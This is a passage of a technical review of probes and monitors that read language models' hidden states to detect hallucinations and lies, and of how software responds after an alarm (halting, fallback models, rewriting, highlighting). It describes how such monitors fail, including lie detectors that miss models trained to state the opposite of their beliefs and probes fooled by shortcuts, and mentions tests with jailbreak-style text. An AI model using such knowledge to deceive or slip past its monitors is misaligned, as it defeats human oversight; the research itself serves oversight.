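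There is also evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while the right one is readable in its hidden states. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions. They read the middle layers just before the answer and checked whether the first token of the correct answer scored higher than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. In one version of the test, a trained probe ranked the correct token first in 27% to 31% of the cases where the model then favoured another token. A control probe trained with random labels did so in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected by chance with nine candidates. Two other methods of reading the layers gave rates of 23% to 43%, but all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

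To explain why the model writes something else, Ruscio and Thompson look at the scores from which it computes its final probabilities:

margin = z_correct − z_rival

Here z_correct is the score of the correct first token, and z_rival is the highest score among the other candidates. If the correct token scores 8 and its rival 9, the margin is −1 and the rival ranks first. The researchers then changed the final hidden state so that it supported the correct token as strongly as is typical in the model's successful answers. This put the correct token first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for a random change of the same size. In the example, raising the correct token's score to 10 would put it first unless the change also raised the rival's score above 10. This can happen because the directions for different tokens overlap.

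Another experiment gives more direct evidence of a stored fact, because it doesn't push the model towards a token chosen by the researchers. For some questions, the model answered correctly with one prompt layout and failed with another. Copying the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the model's layers, produced the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying it from a successful prompt about a different question did so in 0% to 12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts, but the difference is large.

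These results support the first premise, that hidden states carry useful information, much more than they support the third. The decoy test compares the correct answer with wrong ones, so whoever runs it must already know the correct answer. A monitor in use does not have that answer. It might detect that a candidate other than the chosen one had some support in the middle layers, but that candidate could just as well be another wrong answer. Ruscio and Thompson say that their measure should not be read as a belief state.

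The repair produced a fully correct answer in only 31% to 38% of failures, because the first token doesn't determine the rest. Readable failures recovered less often than unreadable failures with similar margins in all eight models, though in three of them the difference could be chance. In the first version of the paper, the code normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted several results. The revised paper corrects this error and withdraws the earlier division of models into two types.

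### Negation, coherence and belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised the main objections to reading truth from hidden states while the technique was still new, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They first rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell, using LLaMA 30B. They trained it on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested it on scientific facts. It was right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer. They then negated the test statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing, as would be expected if the probe's score changed little when the negation reversed the truth. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

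The second method they tested, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation, gives them the scores p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term pushes one of the scores towards 0, so that the probe can't output 0.5 every time. In Levinstein and Herrmann's test on the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones. Those averages give an almost perfect loss of 0.001, but the accuracy was 55%, because the probe had learned which sentences contained a negation.

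Better training data can remove a particular shortcut, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can remove them all. A probe that responds to "true and commonly believed" gets the same training score as one that responds to "true", unless the training set contains true statements that few people believe. Someone also has to label those statements correctly, which is hardest where experts disagree. Requiring coherence doesn't help, since for any property P

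Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" passes the same test. This is the problem of the common misconception again. A probe that has learned "commonly believed" would do well on ordinary facts and give the Great Wall sentence a good score.

Their other objection is that even an accurate probe need not show what the model believes. They compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his beliefs. Following the philosopher Harding, they require that a pattern carry information about truth, that the model use it, and that it be capable of being wrong before it counts as a belief. This objection matters less for a monitor, because an operator needs useful warnings rather than a theory of belief. The practical danger is that the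 relationship the probe learned might not hold on new material, just as the uncle might start making correct predictions.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they consider a largely empirical question. Keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, just as accurate beliefs help an investor who cares only about profit.

### What later probes have fixed

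The negation problem was at least partly a problem of training data, and later researchers trained probes on both plain and negated statements. There has also been some progress in showing that models use what probes detect. Marks and Tegmark changed hidden states along the directions their probes had found, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* cites this as evidence that those directions affect the model's output, but it also warns that such probes may not actually measure "truth".

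The evidence better supports the worry about shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested it by having three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A probe could do well by recognising the instruction to play the character, so the researchers also placed a true answer and a false one after the same instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe based on asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful.

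Another test showed that many of the probes were largely detecting whether a reply followed instructions, which usually goes along with honesty in their training data. The prompt asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The researchers then compared a correct answer that broke the rule, "(13)", with a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, where 0.5 is chance.

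Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that following instructions no longer coincided with answering truthfully. The new probe scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the test with brackets. This result addresses one specific version of the objection, but they expect that other shortcuts remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for shortcuts but only 0.17 on the characters.

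The new probe is also limited as a way to detect hallucinations. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't playing a character, and they define a lie as a statement that contradicts this default answer. Their probe therefore detects when a model departs from what it would normally say, but in a hallucination the normal answer is itself wrong. Their test excludes misconceptions and outdated facts that the model repeats by default.

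Departures from the normal answer are also harder to detect when the falsehood comes from training instead of an instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they otherwise appeared to believe, every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning was right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

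### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

An older proposal tries to avoid the dispute about truth by looking for unusual reasons behind an output. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set it out in 2022. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal information that its output doesn't show. The example is a diamond in a vault, with a model that predicts what the security cameras will see. The method has three steps:

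1. Collect cases in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own computation, of why it predicts that picture. For instance, it might represent a stable object that reflects light into the cameras.
3. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for it.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies. Checking whether the explanation still applies differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A strange input can lead to normal processing, and ARC notes that a model might also behave anomalously on "perfectly-innocuous samples". ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation when it published the proposal.

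ARC argues that a robber may be unable to steal the diamond while leaving the normal explanation for the camera footage intact. If so, every theft has an unusual explanation. But stopping the output at every alarm also requires that every unusual explanation indicate a theft. If the owner takes the diamond out, cleans it and returns it, all between two camera frames, the explanation is unusual but nothing has been stolen.

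Even ARC's direction of the argument can fail for factual errors. An associated hallucination is false, but the model produces it in much the same way as a correct answer, so even a reliable detector of unusual reasons would miss many such errors.

Tests on "quirky" models also show that a model can give a correct answer while in an unusual internal state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced these models, which are trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contains Bob. Bob's rule is unreliable but not always wrong, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 32 different names, because a detector could otherwise succeed by recognising "Alice". They fitted detectors to easy questions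 with names that, like Alice, called for correct answers, and tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two modes on hard questions with new names.

The detector recognised the unusual mode about equally well whether or not the answer was correct. Using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's hidden states, it had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer and 0.79 where it gives a wrong one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.75 and 0.71. A probe trained to separate misconceptions from correct statements distinguished the modes on Mistral with an AUROC of only 0.64.

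Suppose Bob's rule produces 100 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of those 100 are correct. A perfect detector of the unusual mode would flag all 100, so 60% of its alarms would interrupt correct answers. It would also miss every error the model made in its normal mode.

Real detectors were far from perfect, and their performance depended on the task. On Llama, the averages were 0.89 to 0.97 for five kinds of arithmetic but 0.42 to 0.53 for the other five tasks, although the model had not properly learned the faulty rule in some of those. Johnston and colleagues think the method could be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would need better detection and evaluation.

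ARC suggests that after an alarm, engineers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. Retraining requires someone to find the right output, and ARC acknowledges that this may be impossible for some flagged cases.

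## How far published detection scores can be trusted

Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, the probe that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt, is still a standard point of comparison. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six test sets using Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA's AUROC for detecting hallucinated responses was 0.91 on one test set and 0.46 on another. They also ran a few of the methods on two of the sets with eleven other models, which had 4 to 72 billion parameters. They conclude that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from how researchers build the tests.

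### Tests that contain the answer

In four of the six sets, the model's input contains the question, a correct answer and an invented one. A detector can then do well by comparing texts, whether or not the model knows the answer. To test how well such a comparison works, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared the answers by their words alone. They turned each text into a list of word counts, weighting rare words more heavily, and took the cosine between two lists. If all words had equal weight, "Charles Darwin" would have a cosine of 1 with itself, 0.5 with "Charles Dickens" and 0 with "Alfred Wallace".

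The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is the researchers' own probe. It averages the hidden states in four upper layers over the response and learns from the differences between layers. HaloScope learns from unlabeled responses.

| Test set | Answer in prompt | Words alone | SAPLMA | DRIFT | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
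| Legal cases | yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth (supplied documents) | no | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The word comparison uses the reference answer, so it is closer to marking with an answer key than to detection. An AUROC of 0.98 shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular detector uses it. SAPLMA evidently didn't, since it scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. There is more direct evidence that DRIFT did. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

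Some of that drop may have a different cause, because a model's own mistakes are usually harder to detect than false statements written for a test. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) measured this difference using SAPLMA on Llama 2 7B. The original test statements came from templates, and some of the false ones were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". SAPLMA was right about 83% of the time on these statements. Its accuracy was 77% when the false statements were more plausible, and 59% on the model's own answers to trivia questions. The trivia set included only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so the 59% applies to difficult cases, not a typical mix.

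Hidden states give their best results on HaluBench. SAPLMA and DRIFT each averaged 0.88 across the twelve models, and joining the states from several layers did as well as taking differences. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the methods that need no labels as near chance here, but most of these score between 0.50 and 0.68 in their main table, so some carry a weak signal. The table also gives the word comparison an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench, although a diagram in the same paper puts it at about 0.50. If 0.77 is right, the two trained probes beat a text shortcut by much less than they beat chance.

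The trained probes also did poorly on sets they weren't trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of the six sets and tested it on the other five. In 29 of the 30 combinations, AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.60. An operator whose users' questions don't resemble the training set should therefore not expect a score near the reported 0.91.

### Reading text that another model wrote

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none was significantly better than guessing. But their main table also lists two scores outside that range, 0.39 for one method and 0.78 for a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled responses. The 0.78 would be by far the best result on this dataset, and the paper does not explain it.

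Hussain and Kantarcioglu class RAGTruth as "live generation", but none of the twelve models they tested wrote its responses. The dataset is a fixed collection of responses that six models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models) wrote freely and human annotators labelled. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran Llama-3.3-70B over each prompt and response and took the hidden states from that pass, so the model was only reading existing text. The same is probably true of HaluBench, because its 500 responses divide into exactly 250 good and 250 bad, which would be unlikely if each of the twelve models had written its own.

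The RAGTruth result therefore can't show that the hidden states of the model that wrote the text lack a sign of hallucination. But reading the text instead of writing it doesn't explain the failure either, because *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) also used models that only read the text, and its probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth.

The most likely explanation for the gap is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400, and DRIFT represents each response by 49,164 numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, a probe can fit the training set perfectly without learning a pattern that holds for new responses. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe overfitted less severely. On the full hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B, it had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training responses and 0.80 on new ones.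 Compressing each state to 512 numbers raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked about equally well. The two studies also differ in their models, layers and numerical precision, so training data probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Whether the writer's own state holds anything special

Rathmayr and colleagues use a second model, which they call an observer, to read the supplied documents, the question and the finished response in one pass. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response, in a layer near the middle of the stack, and takes a weighted sum of the result. The probe did better than asking the observer directly. When the researchers prompted the four observers to judge whether a response contained anything unsupported, AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.73, although they tried only one prompt.

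Pooling responses from several models somewhat inflates these figures. Suppose two models write 100 responses each, with 10 bad responses from the first and 50 from the second. A detector that based its scores only on which model wrote each response would have an AUROC of 0.74. In RAGTruth, the share of bad responses ranges from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the best observer's average AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.894 for the pooled responses.

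They write that they know of no earlier probe on a model that did not produce the text, but *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) described one the year before. That probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on news summaries. This test also allowed a shortcut, because a GPT-4.1 model had been asked to write the supported and unsupported sentences, and measures of word overlap scored within about 15 points of the probe. The probe's F1 was 0.75 on story endings that contradicted the story, where word overlap helps less. Obeso and colleagues' probes for invented names and dates also lost little accuracy on text from other models.

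A monitor can detect many hallucinations without the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. This is least surprising for RAGTruth, where a response is bad if the supplied documents don't support it, because any capable reader given those documents can check the response against them. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on the writing models' hidden states under the same conditions, so they can't say how much those states would have improved detection.

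Facts recalled from memory are a better test, because one model may know something that another doesn't. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some read that model's hidden states at the end of the question, and others read a different model's. On the full test sets, the model's own states gave no general advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. If both models know who wrote *The Origin of Species* and neither knows an obscure botanist's birth date, a sign that one will fail also predicts that the other will.

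Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own states now predicted its correctness better than a probe on the other model's states in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. In mathematics, the model's own states still gave no advantage. Choosing such questions puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because the other model is right exactly when the first is wrong. But the mathematics questions were chosen the same way and showed no gap, so this disadvantage is unlikely to fully explain the gap on factual questions.

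This is evidence that a writer's state holds a little private information about its factual knowledge. These probes read only the question, so they don't measure what the state might add once the answer has begun. For an operator, the stronger reason to read the writer's states is to save time, since an observer took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response on a fast chip.

### Distance and length among 46 measures

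In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, each of which had written some of RAGTruth's responses. They ran each model over its own stored responses. This recovers the model's hidden states from when it generated them, as long as the prompt, model and numerical precision are the same, because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position.

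The study compared 46 measures of uncertainty on RAGTruth and three other tasks: short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist. The measures use token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, attention, the model's assessment of its own answer, or distance in hidden-state space.

The distance measures, which come closest to an expected region, did badly. Across three models and four tasks, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst measures in ten of twelve comparisons. A version designed to be less sensitive to outliers was among the five worst in seven. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response need not look unusual, because it comes from the same model as other responses. Associated hallucinations raise the same objection to the third premise.

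But two choices made this a harsh test. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole response before measuring the distance, an approach Vazhentsev and colleagues had already found to work poorly. They also fitted the region to each task's training examples, apparently without removing incorrect responses. Between 57% and 96% of the test responses counted as errors, depending on the model and task. If the training responses had similar error rates, the region described typical output, most of which was wrong. The result is good evidence against using distance from typical output to find hallucinations, but weaker evidence against using a boundary around carefully selected acceptable states and scoring each token.

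No other measure was reliable everywhere. A measure based on how closely sampled answers agree in meaning had the highest average AUROC on short questions, 0.75, but scored only 0.45 on RAGTruth. For a given model, the ranking of the 46 measures on one task was almost unrelated to their ranking on another.

On RAGTruth, counting the tokens in a response gave an average AUROC of 0.69, as good as the best uncertainty measure. For Llama 2 13B, token count was the best signal, at 0.75. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of that model's responses and 85% of the longest fifth, presumably because a longer response has more chances to go wrong. Among responses of similar length, token count was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57.

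Response length can also inflate a detector's AUROC even if the detector doesn't use length as an input. Many monitors score a response by its highest-scoring token. Suppose the token scores are random, every bad response has 400 tokens and every good one has 200. In any pair of one bad and one good response, the highest of the 600 scores has a two-thirds chance of being in the bad one, so the monitor's AUROC is 0.67.

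Researchers can check how much response length explains a detection score by comparing only responses of similar length. When Rathmayr and colleagues did so, their best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of their result. Agnimo and colleagues, however, found that the probability of the whole response stayed informative at every length for Mistral 7B but was near or below chance for both Llama models.

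### Which doubts could apply to PCNET

Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test PCNET, the density model with reported AUROCs of up to 0.99. They give no evidence that PCNET's prompts contained both answers, so their most serious criticism may not apply to it.

PCNET's scores may partly reflect differences in length or style between factual and hallucinated answers. Nielsen and colleagues trained it on paired states from the two kinds of answer, so it could have learned any such differences. They didn't compare it with a method that learns from wording alone, which would have tested this. They did compare it with a judge that checks whether the supplied passage supports the answer. The judge scored only 0.56 to 0.58 on two of the three easier datasets, so this kind of text comparison can't account for PCNET's results on those two.

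Detection scores may also be high because the tests are easy. HaloScope scored 0.97 in PCNET's tests on the CoQA dataset, but at most 0.67 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests. The gap could come from different models and implementations, or from pairs of answers in CoQA that are unusually easy to tell apart. HaloScope did badly in both papers on TruthfulQA, the only dataset they share.

PCNET's detection results use the hidden state at the last token, so they measure how well it classifies finished answers. A correction method has to act before the answer is finished.

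### From finished responses to live ones

The audits share that last limitation. They score whole responses or, in one case, questions, and an AUROC for whole responses doesn't measure when a monitor raises its score. Suppose a 200-token response gives a false date at token 50. One monitor raises its score at token 52 and another at token 198. Both count as successful detections, but only the first could have stopped the response soon after the error.

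Some of the methods would need changes before they could run live. DRIFT takes 1.2 seconds to process a response after the model has computed the hidden states, and a model generating 50 tokens per second would write 60 tokens in that time. The observer probes average hidden states over the whole response. In a smaller training run, averaging gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the state at the second-to-last token. A live monitor can keep a running average, but it has few states to average early in a response.

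The audits could also underestimate how well a live monitor would detect errors, because averaging over a whole response dilutes the signal from a short error. A token-level method might therefore work well even where a whole-response method scores poorly.

The choice of models also limits these results. The models that generated RAGTruth's responses all date from 2023, Agnimo and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran most of their methods on a single model. None of the audits covers the strongest current models, whose errors may be rarer and more plausible.

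RAGTruth would allow a more direct test, because its annotators marked the unsupported words and four of the six models that wrote its responses have public weights. Agnimo and colleagues suggest using such marks to see whether uncertainty rises where the hallucination occurs. Researchers could also run each of these four models over its own responses, stop each response at the first alarm, count the false interruptions, and measure the delay in tokens. Stored text is enough for this, because stopping a response doesn't change anything before the stop. Testing a method that corrects the text, such as PCNET, requires live generation, because each token it replaces changes what the model writes next.

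## What the system does after an alarm

The fifth premise of the argument for halting is that stopping is better than going on. Suppose a share q of alarms are right, stopping prevents harm H when the alarm is right, and the user loses L when it is wrong. Stopping beats going on if

q·H > (1 − q)·L

In the earlier example with one bad reply in 1,000 and a 1% false positive rate, only 8% of halts were justified, so H would have to be more than 11.5 times L. Instructions for a weapon easily meet that condition, but a wrong date in a history essay usually doesn't. The software can also respond in other ways, many of which disrupt the user less than a halt when the alarm is wrong.

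Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The answer recommends fluids and rest, gives a dose of paracetamol, and then explains how many doses are safe in a day and which symptoms need a doctor. The correct dose for this child is 300 mg. A monitor raises an alarm just after the model writes the dose, which may be 300 mg or 3,000 mg.

| Response | What the parent sees | What a false alarm costs | Defect it suits |
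|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text off | Fluids, rest and the dose, then nothing | The daily limit and the warning signs | Long dangerous procedures |
| Replace it with a refusal or "I don't know" | No advice | The whole answer | Forbidden content, short factual answers |
| Hand over to another model | An answer partly or wholly by a second model | Quality, if the second model is weaker | Sensitive topics with many harmless requests |
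| Pause for a second judge | A short wait, then the rest or a halt | The wait, if the judge is right | Harm that is plain from the text |
| Go back and rewrite | A new sentence, perhaps with another dose | Time, and possibly the right dose | One bad claim in a sound reply |
| Look the fact up | A wait, then a checked dose | The wait | Facts found in a reliable reference |
| Mark the words and continue | The full answer with the dose highlighted | Some confidence in a correct dose | Errors the reader can check |
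| Adjust the hidden states | An answer with no visible sign of a change | Possibly worse wording or a worse dose | Drift in the model's character |

### What an application receives

Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all offer filters that can stop a reply partway, and their documentation explains what a developer has to do next. Developers would face the same problems if an internal monitor raised the alarm.

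After an alarm, Claude's stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category and an explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that this arrives as a successful response, so a developer who tracks only error rates will miss it. The application should show the user its own message. It must also remove or rephrase the turn that led to the refusal, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the refusals will continue, and even a harmless follow-up question could fail.

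Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to discard any partial output, but if they have turned on server-side fallback, a second Claude model can continue from the partial text on the same stream. A marker in the data shows where the second model took over. If the application isn't streaming, the software drops the partial text and the second model starts over.

Anthropic built these filters for misuse, not medical errors, but the choice between a streamed handover and a fresh start would also matter for the dose. In a streamed handover, "3,000 mg" stays on the screen and becomes part of the second model's input. The second model might correct the number or go on to explain how to measure out that dose. A fresh start removes the number from both the screen and the input.

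A false alarm can also affect later turns. After a handover, the software sends the rest of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, though this isn't guaranteed. The developer pays for both the text streamed before the stop and the second attempt. According to an Anthropic help page, users of Anthropic's own apps can edit a blocked message and try again, or send it unchanged to a less capable model.

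Microsoft and Amazon let developers choose between delaying text and possibly having to withdraw it. By default, the software checks each chunk of text before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, users see the text immediately while the check runs in the background. Microsoft promises in *Content streaming* to give a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token and 50 tokens per second, a model writes that much in about five seconds, and it is enough to show the parent most of a short answer.

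Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The application receives the opening words one at a time and only later receives a notice that the text contains protected material. The notice includes character positions so that the application can find and remove the passage. Microsoft strongly recommends building in this removal step. It suggests the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools.

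Amazon's asynchronous mode blocks the chunks that follow a detected problem. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, this mode does not support masking sensitive information. This is presumably because the information may already have reached the user.

### What a halt cannot undo

If the parent has already read "3,000 mg", deleting the number may not be enough, because the parent can still remember it. The application should also say that the number was wrong. Halting immediately after the dose could make matters worse, because the parent wouldn't see the daily limit in the next sentence, which might have shown them that something was wrong.

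Half-written code has a similar problem. A program cut off in the middle of a line usually won't run, which makes the fault obvious, but a fragment that does run is more dangerous. Suppose the model is writing a script to delete a table of customers and then load a corrected copy. If the monitor stops the model between those two steps, the script will still run, and it will delete the table without replacing it.

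Code rarely has to run before it is finished, so a developer can wait and check the whole file, which is easier to judge than a fragment. As one alternative to scanning continuously during generation, AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends a "pre-commit hook", a check that runs before new code enters a project's recorded history.

Stopping is hardest when the model is an agent, which acts by calling tools that send messages, edit files or make payments. Stopping the model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email, so the best time to check is after the model has written a tool call and before the software carries it out. Even then, stopping can leave a job half done. If an agent is stopped after cancelling a flight but before booking the replacement, its user is worse off than if it had never started or had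 been allowed to finish.

A handover to another model adds the risk of repeating an action. Anthropic passes the second model only the text of the interrupted reply, without the first model's tool calls. On the next turn, the developer must also drop calls to the application's own tools from before the handover, along with any call to Anthropic's tools that has no result. If the application had already made a payment at the first model's request, the second model could request it again. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, when a developer retries manually and the second model continues the partial reply, completed calls to Anthropic's own tools don't run again. The application still needs a separate record of what its own tools have already done.

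### Checking before stopping

If the judge is accurate, a second-stage check reduces the effect of a false alarm to a pause, and the parent might not notice one as short as TrajGuard's. But a judge that reads only the text needs the correct dose to catch a wrong one. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, it may repeat the error, especially if the wrong number comes from a strong but misleading association.

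The software could instead extract the medicine and the child's weight and check the dose against a medical reference. A false alarm would then only delay the reply by the time the search takes. However, this requires a monitor that flags particular words, like the entity probes from Obeso and colleagues, because an alarm on a whole reply doesn't identify what to look up.

An operator may also prefer to look up every dose, whatever the monitor's score. Hidden states can't show that the recommended dose changed after training, and a wrong dose matters enough to justify the extra searches. The monitor is more useful for choosing which of the many less important facts in a long reply to check.

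### Going back and rewriting

C-SafeGen, the claim-by-claim method from Kang and colleagues, would keep the rest of the answer. Its guard model reads text, though an internal monitor could trigger the same kind of rewrite. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes until a full stop, line break or similar token becomes probable enough, and the current claim has reached a minimum length.
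2. The guard scores the reply so far.
3. If the score for "safe" does not exceed the highest score for an unwanted category by a set margin, the software returns to the end of the previous claim and the model tries again.
4. If the model remains stuck for too long, the software disturbs its stored internal results, for example by adding random noise, to produce more varied attempts.

In the fever example, the system would keep the advice about fluids and have the model rewrite the dose. The application has to hold back each claim until it passes the check, so that the parent doesn't see a sentence appear and then change.

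The guarantee comes from a calibration set of N replies produced by the whole procedure. The guard gives each a risk between 0 and 1, and the average is R. Kang and colleagues calculate two upper limits and use the lower. The first is the value b above R for which

N · [R·ln(R/b) + (1 − R)·ln((1 − R)/(1 − b))] = ln(1/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With an average risk of 5% and δ = 5%, the lower of the two limits is about 12% for 100 replies and 7.5% for 500.

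The proof bounds only the average risk across replies, although the theorem is written as a limit on the risk of a single reply. An average of 7.5% could mean that about one reply in 13 is plainly dangerous and the rest are harmless. The guarantee also holds only if users' requests resemble the calibration set, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

They also state that, if one bad claim always makes the whole reply bad, rewriting produces the same mix of replies as discarding every bad reply and starting again. This isn't true in general, because the software redraws only the latest claim. Suppose half of all replies to the parent recommend rest and half recommend a medicine. All the rest replies are acceptable, but only one in ten medicine replies gives an acceptable dose. Discarding bad replies would leave 5 medicine replies for every 50 rest replies, so 9% of the remaining replies would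 recommend the medicine. If the software rewrites only the dose, 50% of replies still recommend it.

This matters when the guard is imperfect, because every new attempt is another chance for a wrong dose to get through. Suppose the guard passes every right dose and 10% of wrong ones. If the model's doses are wrong 90% of the time, 100 first attempts produce 10 right doses and 9 wrong ones that pass. If the operator stops the other 81 answers, 9% of parents see a wrong dose, compared with 47% if the operator keeps rewriting each answer until it passes. If the model is wrong only 10% of the time, stopping shows a wrong dose to 1.0% of parents and rewriting to 1.1%. Rewriting therefore suits a model that usually gets the claim right, and the operator should limit the number of attempts.

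Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen with Llama-3.1-8B and a model listed in the paper as Llama-3.1-13B, a size Meta did not release. They used two collections of harmful requests, with text added to defeat the models' safety training. C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk of the methods compared, and every setting certified for a 10% limit stayed below it in the tests. It took about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 when the software reused stored results for claims that had passed. Writing ten replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and resulted in a higher risk. The experiments don't measure how often C-SafeGen rewrites a good claim or whether its answers to harmless questions stay useful.

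Token-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, makes smaller repairs. It finds the lowest-scoring token in a weak passage and has the model rewrite it together with its two neighbours, up to three times. To save time, it leaves later passages unchanged. This could produce a contradiction if a later sentence depends on the original text, for example by giving the number of tablets for a dose that has since been changed. Token-Guard does check the coherence of the whole answer afterwards.

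### Marking words and telling the user

Marking doubtful words preserves the whole answer. On the earlier page with 45 entities, five of them fabricated, the monitor would mark seven or eight, about half wrongly. A reader could check those much faster than all 45, but may trust the one or two unmarked fabrications, assuming that the software has verified them.

Highlighting the dose and advising the parent to ask a pharmacist would probably be better for the parent than a halt. The parent would still see the daily limit and the warning signs, and a false alarm would only lead to one extra question. But the highlight has to make clear what to do. A parent with a feverish child at night might ignore a faint underline, or might give no medicine because of an unexplained warning. Highlighting makes no sense for a weapon recipe, since it would leave the dangerous text in place.

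When the alarm signals a possible error, answering "I don't know" is more honest than stopping without explanation, but it can remove a lot of useful information, as the SimpleQA experiment showed. In a long answer, the software could apply "I don't know" only to the dose and keep the rest.

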